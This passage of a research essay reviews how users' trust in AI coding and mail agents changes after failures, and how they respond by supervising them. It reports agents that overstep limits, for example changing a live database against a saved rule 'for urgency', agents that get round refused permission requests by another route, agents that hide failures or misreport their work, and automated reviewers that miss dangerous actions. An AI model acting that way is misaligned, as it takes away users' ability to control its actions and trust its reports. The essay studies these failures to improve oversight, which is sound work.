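In other studies, distrust spreads much further. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care was mistakenly cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The ratings averaged 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a modest difference (d = 0.36). The results were nearly the same with other stories in a nationally representative sample and a sample of people in technology.

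To test whether the difference arose only because people expect more errors from algorithms, the researchers told another 502 people that between 35% and 40% of such calculations were inaccurate. The difference remained and was somewhat larger (d = 0.55).

Distrust spread from one algorithm to others because participants thought algorithms were more similar to one another than people are (5.60 versus 4.46). When the researchers described the algorithms as having little in common, the effect disappeared. Participants also placed the cause of the error inside the algorithm more than inside the person, but this didn't account for the spread, and neither did how much they knew about AI. Distrust can therefore spread after an ordinary bug, even if nobody sees the mistake as a lasting trait of the machine.

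Distrust also spreads after deliberate harm. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), some participants read about an office assistant that intentionally downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software. In the first experiment, with about 720 people, the bad assistant made participants expect more immoral behavior from assistants of the same kind, whether human or chatbot.

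The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked participants about humans and AIs in general. After reading about a bad AI, participants rated AIs as more likely to act immorally (3.61 out of 7, against 2.51 after the harmless version). Reading about a bad human barely changed their view of humans (4.15 against 4.05). The difference between the shifts was statistically clear but fairly small (partial η² = 0.04). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, though participants' opinion of AIs fell further because it had started higher, and even after the bad AI they still expected less immorality from AIs than from humans.

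Longoni's team studied errors and Manoli's studied deliberate harm, and they used different questions, so their results can't show whether people generalize more from an error or from deliberate harm. Testing this would require giving people the same incident with different explanations.

Users can also wrongly extend their trust or distrust of an agent from one kind of task to another. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study which found that people expect an AI to find the same things hard as a person does, and that they infer too much about its overall performance when it fails at something people find easy. An agent that fixes a difficult bug and then miscounts the files it changed may lose trust as a programmer, although the miscount is weak evidence of how well it programs.

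People may judge the company less harshly. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused harm, because they held the algorithm less responsible. This probably wouldn't help a company accused of secretly weakening its model, since the accusation is about a human decision.

When a problem comes from the model, a user has some reason to watch for it in other products that run the same model, because they may share it. A bug in one product's harness gives no such reason. In the 2026 dispute over Claude Code, the faults didn't affect the API, so a user who stopped trusting the model everywhere gave up a service that was working normally.

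### Does calling it a bug preserve trust?

Users may lose trust in an agent even if they regard its failure as a bug, because failures of ability reduce trust, as failures of integrity do. Before their main experiments, Kim and colleagues had 71 students rate the accountant just before and just after the accusation, with no apology or denial. The students' willingness to take a risk on her fell by 1.48 points whether the accusation was ignorance or intent. Their willingness to hire her fell by 2.8 points for intent and by a smaller but still large 2.0 points for ignorance.

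Blaming a bug also protects trust less when the misbehavior keeps recurring. People excuse one poor performance because a competent person can have a bad day, but that excuse gets weaker with each repetition. *When Robots Say No* cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which robots broke trust several times and then tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations. None of these fully restored people's belief in the robot's integrity or returned trust to its original level. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises also become less effective at restoring perceived ability as violations accumulate. Repetition may even change the diagnosis, because a user who has heard "it was a bug" five times may start to attribute the misbehavior to a trait of the agent or to a company that doesn't care.

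A recurring bug can reduce reliance more than a single breach, even for a user who feels no resentment. Suppose an agent saves the user ten minutes when it succeeds at a task and wastes three hours when it fails. It saves time overall only if it fails in fewer than about one task in 19 (10 / 190 is about 5.3%). If a bug causes a failure in one of every ten large inboxes, the user loses an average of nine minutes per inbox and should stop giving the agent those inboxes, however innocent the cause. An agent that has broken a rule once in 200 tasks still saves an average of about nine minutes per task.

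The calculation assumes that past failures are a fair guide to future ones. That may be true of a bug, especially one that occurs under known conditions, and a user could keep giving the agent small inboxes. But an agent that breaks rules when they interfere with its task, or when nobody is checking, could fail more often on the work that matters most, so users have good reason to give one deliberate breach more weight than its frequency suggests. Unlike a sincere-sounding apology, an explanation can identify what led to the breach, which helps if the user can change it, for example by removing a permission.

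So far, answers to this question are mostly extrapolated from research on people, robots and stock-market games. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 users how they responded to different types of agent failure, but each type had its own scenario, so the survey can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the scenario. A direct test would show everyone the same deleted files, tell some people the deletion was a bug and others that it was a deliberate breach, repeat the deletion for some participants in each group, and then record which tasks they still give the agent. Trust ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because people may keep using an agent they distrust if it saves them enough time.

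## How does the diagnosis change the way users supervise agents?

People who keep using an agent after it has failed them often change how they supervise it. They may rewrite their instructions, take away some of its access or check more of its work. The change that helps depends on what caused the failure, so a user with the wrong diagnosis can do extra work without being better protected.

### What 73 experienced users would change

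In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 people who often used agents about the 23 kinds of failure in their Reddit taxonomy. For each kind, a language model turned real posts into three scenarios of about 150 words that described what an agent did without naming the failure. Each person judged five kinds, which gave 365 sets of ratings, or 14 to 17 for each kind. They said whether each failure had happened to them, then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easily they would notice it and how willing they would be to delegate again.

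Before seeing any scenarios, participants tried to recall a failure of their own. Only 36 described a specific one that fitted the definition, and together their accounts covered just 14 of the 23 kinds. How often people recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many later said they had experienced it (ρ = −0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). For example, 13 of the 16 people who were asked about excessive flattery or apologies had experienced it, but nobody had recalled it. The Reddit counts were also unrelated to how many people had experienced each kind (ρ = 0.03). With so few recalled accounts, the ranking would be noisy even if everyone's memory were perfect. Still, users who rely on memory to decide what to guard against will probably overlook some common failures.

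Participants expected the kinds of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61 across the 23 kinds). They gave average severity ratings of 4.24 to bypassing a security control and 4.14 to exposing information, but only 1.83 to an agent misstating what tools it has. People may consider a failure serious partly because it is hard to see. These were predictions, and nobody tested whether participants would notice the failures. Few participants had experienced a security bypass (5 of 17) or exposed information (1 of 14), which could mean that these failures are rare or that people had missed them.

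People who had experienced a failure judged it more mildly than people who had not but found it plausible. The second group rated it 0.60 points more serious and 0.48 points harder to notice, and were 0.87 points less willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. But everyone in the survey still used agents, so it missed anyone who had stopped using them after a serious failure.

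Participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed giving the agent new instructions as a long-term remedy (36% of proposed remedies). Participants tended to suggest changing an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority, and checking the work themselves when it had misreported its work or cheated on a measure of success. Those who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions.

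One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand. Afterwards they spelled out the limits of each task and reviewed the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. They rated the failure only "slightly serious" and were still somewhat likely to delegate again, so a mild rating doesn't mean the failure took little work to repair.

### From diagnosis to remedy

Someone who thinks an agent misunderstood will probably rewrite the instruction, while someone who blames a trait of the agent or willful disregard will probably restrict its access or check its work. This is an inference, because Mittal and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought had caused each failure. Rewriting an instruction is also the easiest remedy to try, whatever the cause. And checking an agent's work makes sense after a false report, whether the agent lied or a tool gave it wrong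 information.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this, with a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among developers who stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, 66% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who stepped in because an agent had used too much time or money, 63% wanted agents to pause when they used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Developers seem to want safeguards against the problems they have seen. But only 14 of the 70 combinations of problem and safeguard showed a clear link, and apart from misunderstanding, the problems were mostly symptoms rather than causes.

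| Remedy | Diagnosis it suits | When it won't help |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The request was unclear | The harness drops the instruction, or the model tends to break it |
| Less access | A trait or willful disregard | The agent does the damage with access it still needs |
| Checking the work | A trait or willful disregard, especially after false reports | The user has no time, or the damage doesn't show in the finished work |

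Restricting access can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in a text it reads, or the model is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. The diagnosis still matters to whoever has to repair the agent and to a user who needs it to do the job properly.

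### Meiklejohn's 64 incidents

In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes how he came to prefer enforced limits to written rules. He used Claude Code to build an app for live music fans. One feature, which was supposed to mark a concert as live when it started, broke seven times in 13 days. He had the agent log every mistake, and by 3 April 2026 the log had 64 incidents, some with more than one label.

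| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Released work without testing it | 31 |
| Knew a rule and broke it | 19 |
| Hid or swallowed a failure | 13 |
| Didn't consider how users would experience a change | 11 |
| Didn't verify an assumption | 9 |

On 2 April, Meiklejohn told Claude that a band was on stage and the app wasn't working. Claude changed the live database directly, despite a saved rule that all such changes must go through migrations, which are scripts that record each change. When he asked why, Claude said it had put urgency first. He concluded that Claude had remembered the rule but made a wrong "judgment call", which is close to willful disregard.

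The evidence for this is weaker than 19 incidents would suggest. The agent itself logged the incidents, and Meiklejohn often infers that it knew a rule because it could explain the rule when he confronted it. Like other confessions, such an explanation doesn't show that the rule was in the agent's context when it acted. He also didn't compare urgent requests with calm ones. Asking for the same repair with and without mentioning the concert would test whether urgency made the difference.

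Meiklejohn changed his supervision in two ways, only one of which depends on his diagnosis that urgency caused the misbehavior. He now thinks nobody should tell an agent during a live event that something is broken. If urgency wasn't the cause, this does little but delay the repair. He also requires a safeguard in code after every incident. When he first asked for one, the agent recorded a promise to check its queries. When he objected, it added a rule to CLAUDE.md, and he logged that as another incident.

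He says the safeguards that worked were automatic. The agent, he writes, will obey a block but work around an instruction. One hook blocks direct changes to the database, and another check rejects code submissions that lack the required form. A third stops a release if anyone restores a condition that had made the app skip concerts. He had 56 safeguards running by the time he wrote the post.

He reports that some kinds of incident became rarer, but gives no figures. His claim that written rules don't work goes too far, because a log of failures leaves out the times the agent obeyed them. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule made deletions rarer, but not rare enough to rely on it to protect a live database. Automatic checks also catch faults not caused by disobedience. The concert feature first failed because the server lacked time-zone data, and it failed on 3 April because another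 agent, Cursor, had added a duplicate of an existing concert under a slightly different venue name.

Enforced limits can have gaps too. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests for permission. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Refusing one command doesn't rule out other ways of getting the same result, and the refusal may not make clear whether the user objected to the command or to the result.

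### How closely users watch

Many limits only make the agent ask permission first, so they depend on someone reading the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts. Most requests may well be reasonable, but the company also says people stop reviewing them closely after seeing enough of them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of using an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

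Experienced users rely less on approvals and interrupt more. Anthropic studied millions of interactions in a report published in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to 9%. The longest stretches of unsupervised work now exceed 40 minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

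These figures fit a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, but they may also have simpler explanations. Anthropic notes, in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never liked. A turn also contains more work when nobody has to approve each step, so there is more to interrupt. And people who dislike agents are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. The published figures don't show whether a failure, or a user's explanation of one, led anyone to change how they supervised the agent.

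Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve agents' actions without close review. They asked about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of the developers who knew of a problem, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The causation could run either way, since people who approve freely may see more go wrong.

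Careful checking of an agent's code didn't carry over to its actions either. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, about the same as other developers (67%). This is a problem for anyone who responds to misbehavior by checking the finished work, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did. (Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought is perfectly sensible, so these figures don't measure carelessness alone.)

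Setting rules in advance is one possible solution to the problem of tired users. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and another left these decisions to an automated reviewer. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

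People who set rules were the least protected from overreach. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was at work, and they then usually approved its requests. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, users had approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel safer. A user who restricts an agent because it seems untrustworthy gains little from an "ask" rule if they then approve whatever it asks to do.

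Automated review avoids fatigue but makes its own mistakes. Anthropic tested auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions, and found that the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed about nine of 52 dangerous ones (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The reviewer never sees the agent's own messages, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than no checks, but arguably less safe than careful human review of every action. Willison noted in August 2026 that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases, though he prefers it to constant requests for approval.

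### The moral crumple zone

When supervision fails, people often blame the supervisor. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, even if they could barely control what happened, and this protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane they had only been monitoring.

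*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which applies the idea to military teams, points out that some operators in this position understand what is happening but can't affect it, while others don't understand it at all. Users of agents can be in either situation. Summer Yue watched her mail disappear and couldn't use her phone to stop the agent. The Claude Code user whose safety rules never loaded didn't know anything was wrong until days after the agent corrupted a file.

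To judge whether blame is fair, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether the person could realistically have acted differently and whether they understood the situation well enough. The developer who lost 48,000 working files could have kept a remote backup and presumably knew what backups are for, so it is fair to say he could have limited the loss, though this doesn't make him responsible for the faulty clean-up script. Telling users they should have granted less access is harder to justify, because they would have had to know which permission mattered. The user whose permission rules stopped working in "demo mode" had restricted the agent's access, but the product switched off the restrictions without notice.

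Users choose what their agents are permitted to do. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and the setting that turns off every prompt has the word "dangerously" in its name. More than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey restricted what their agents could access, so setting limits is possible. Users who turn off the prompts and leave an agent alone with the only copy of their files could have foreseen the risk.

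However, users can choose only among the options a company provides. Anthropic describes the sandbox, its safer alternative to constant permission prompts, as high-maintenance. Wang and colleagues conclude from their 695 incidents that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that developers change their share of responsibility when they decide how much supervision to expect from users. If a company knows that its users accept 93% of prompts, it has little reason to treat each approval as a considered decision.

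*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes holding the people who configure an agent entirely responsible for it, so that nobody can blame the agent's "decisions". This would work well against a company that blames its software. For an individual user it could make the crumple zone worse, because the user sets the permissions while the company sets the defaults and decides what each permission covers. The paper also recommends that firms be strictly liable, meaning liable even when not at fault, and that regulators rely on automatically captured records instead of agents' explanations. These records would at least help show whether the user or the company chose the setting that allowed the damage.

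### Interfaces that could help

Users might supervise agents better if products made it easier to see what had gone wrong. Mittal and colleagues suggest several features for this, though they have not tested any of them. A preview of the whole job before the agent starts could let the user correct a misunderstanding early. While the agent works, the interface could group its actions by the goal each one serves instead of listing them in order. Afterwards, screenshots or short replays could show what it did, so that users needn't rely on the agent's report. A quick way to flag odd behavior as it happens would help with failures that people later forget.

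Showing users more information is unlikely to be enough. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a permanent record of what the agent had done, but 42.1% said they sometimes skimmed or skipped its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A log can be useful after a failure even if nobody wants to read it during the work. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected "diffs", which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. The researchers suggest that previewing a command's changes in a similar way might improve approvals, but this is untested.

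The evidence is better for checking the work in stages. Kumar and colleagues found that developers who gave Cursor an issue piece by piece solved more of their issues than those who handed over the whole issue at once. The developers chose their own approach, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) directly tested the timing of checks. They first watched eight people use agents. These users tended to check the result, read through the steps from the beginning to find the error, correct it, and have the agent redo everything after it. The later they checked, the more steps they had to search and the more the agent had to redo.

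Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of going wrong (these numbers are invented). It finishes without an error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A user who checks only at the end will usually have to search through all 20 steps. Checking every five steps limits the search to five but interrupts the user three more times. Zhou and colleagues built a model that balances searching against interruptions and places the checks where the expected total time is shortest.

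In one study, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The time saving is a solid result, but "diagnosis" in this study means finding the step that went wrong, not working out why. If an agent deletes the wrong folder at step 12, an intermediate check can lead the user to that step, but it won't show whether the agent had by then lost a rule that would have prevented the deletion.
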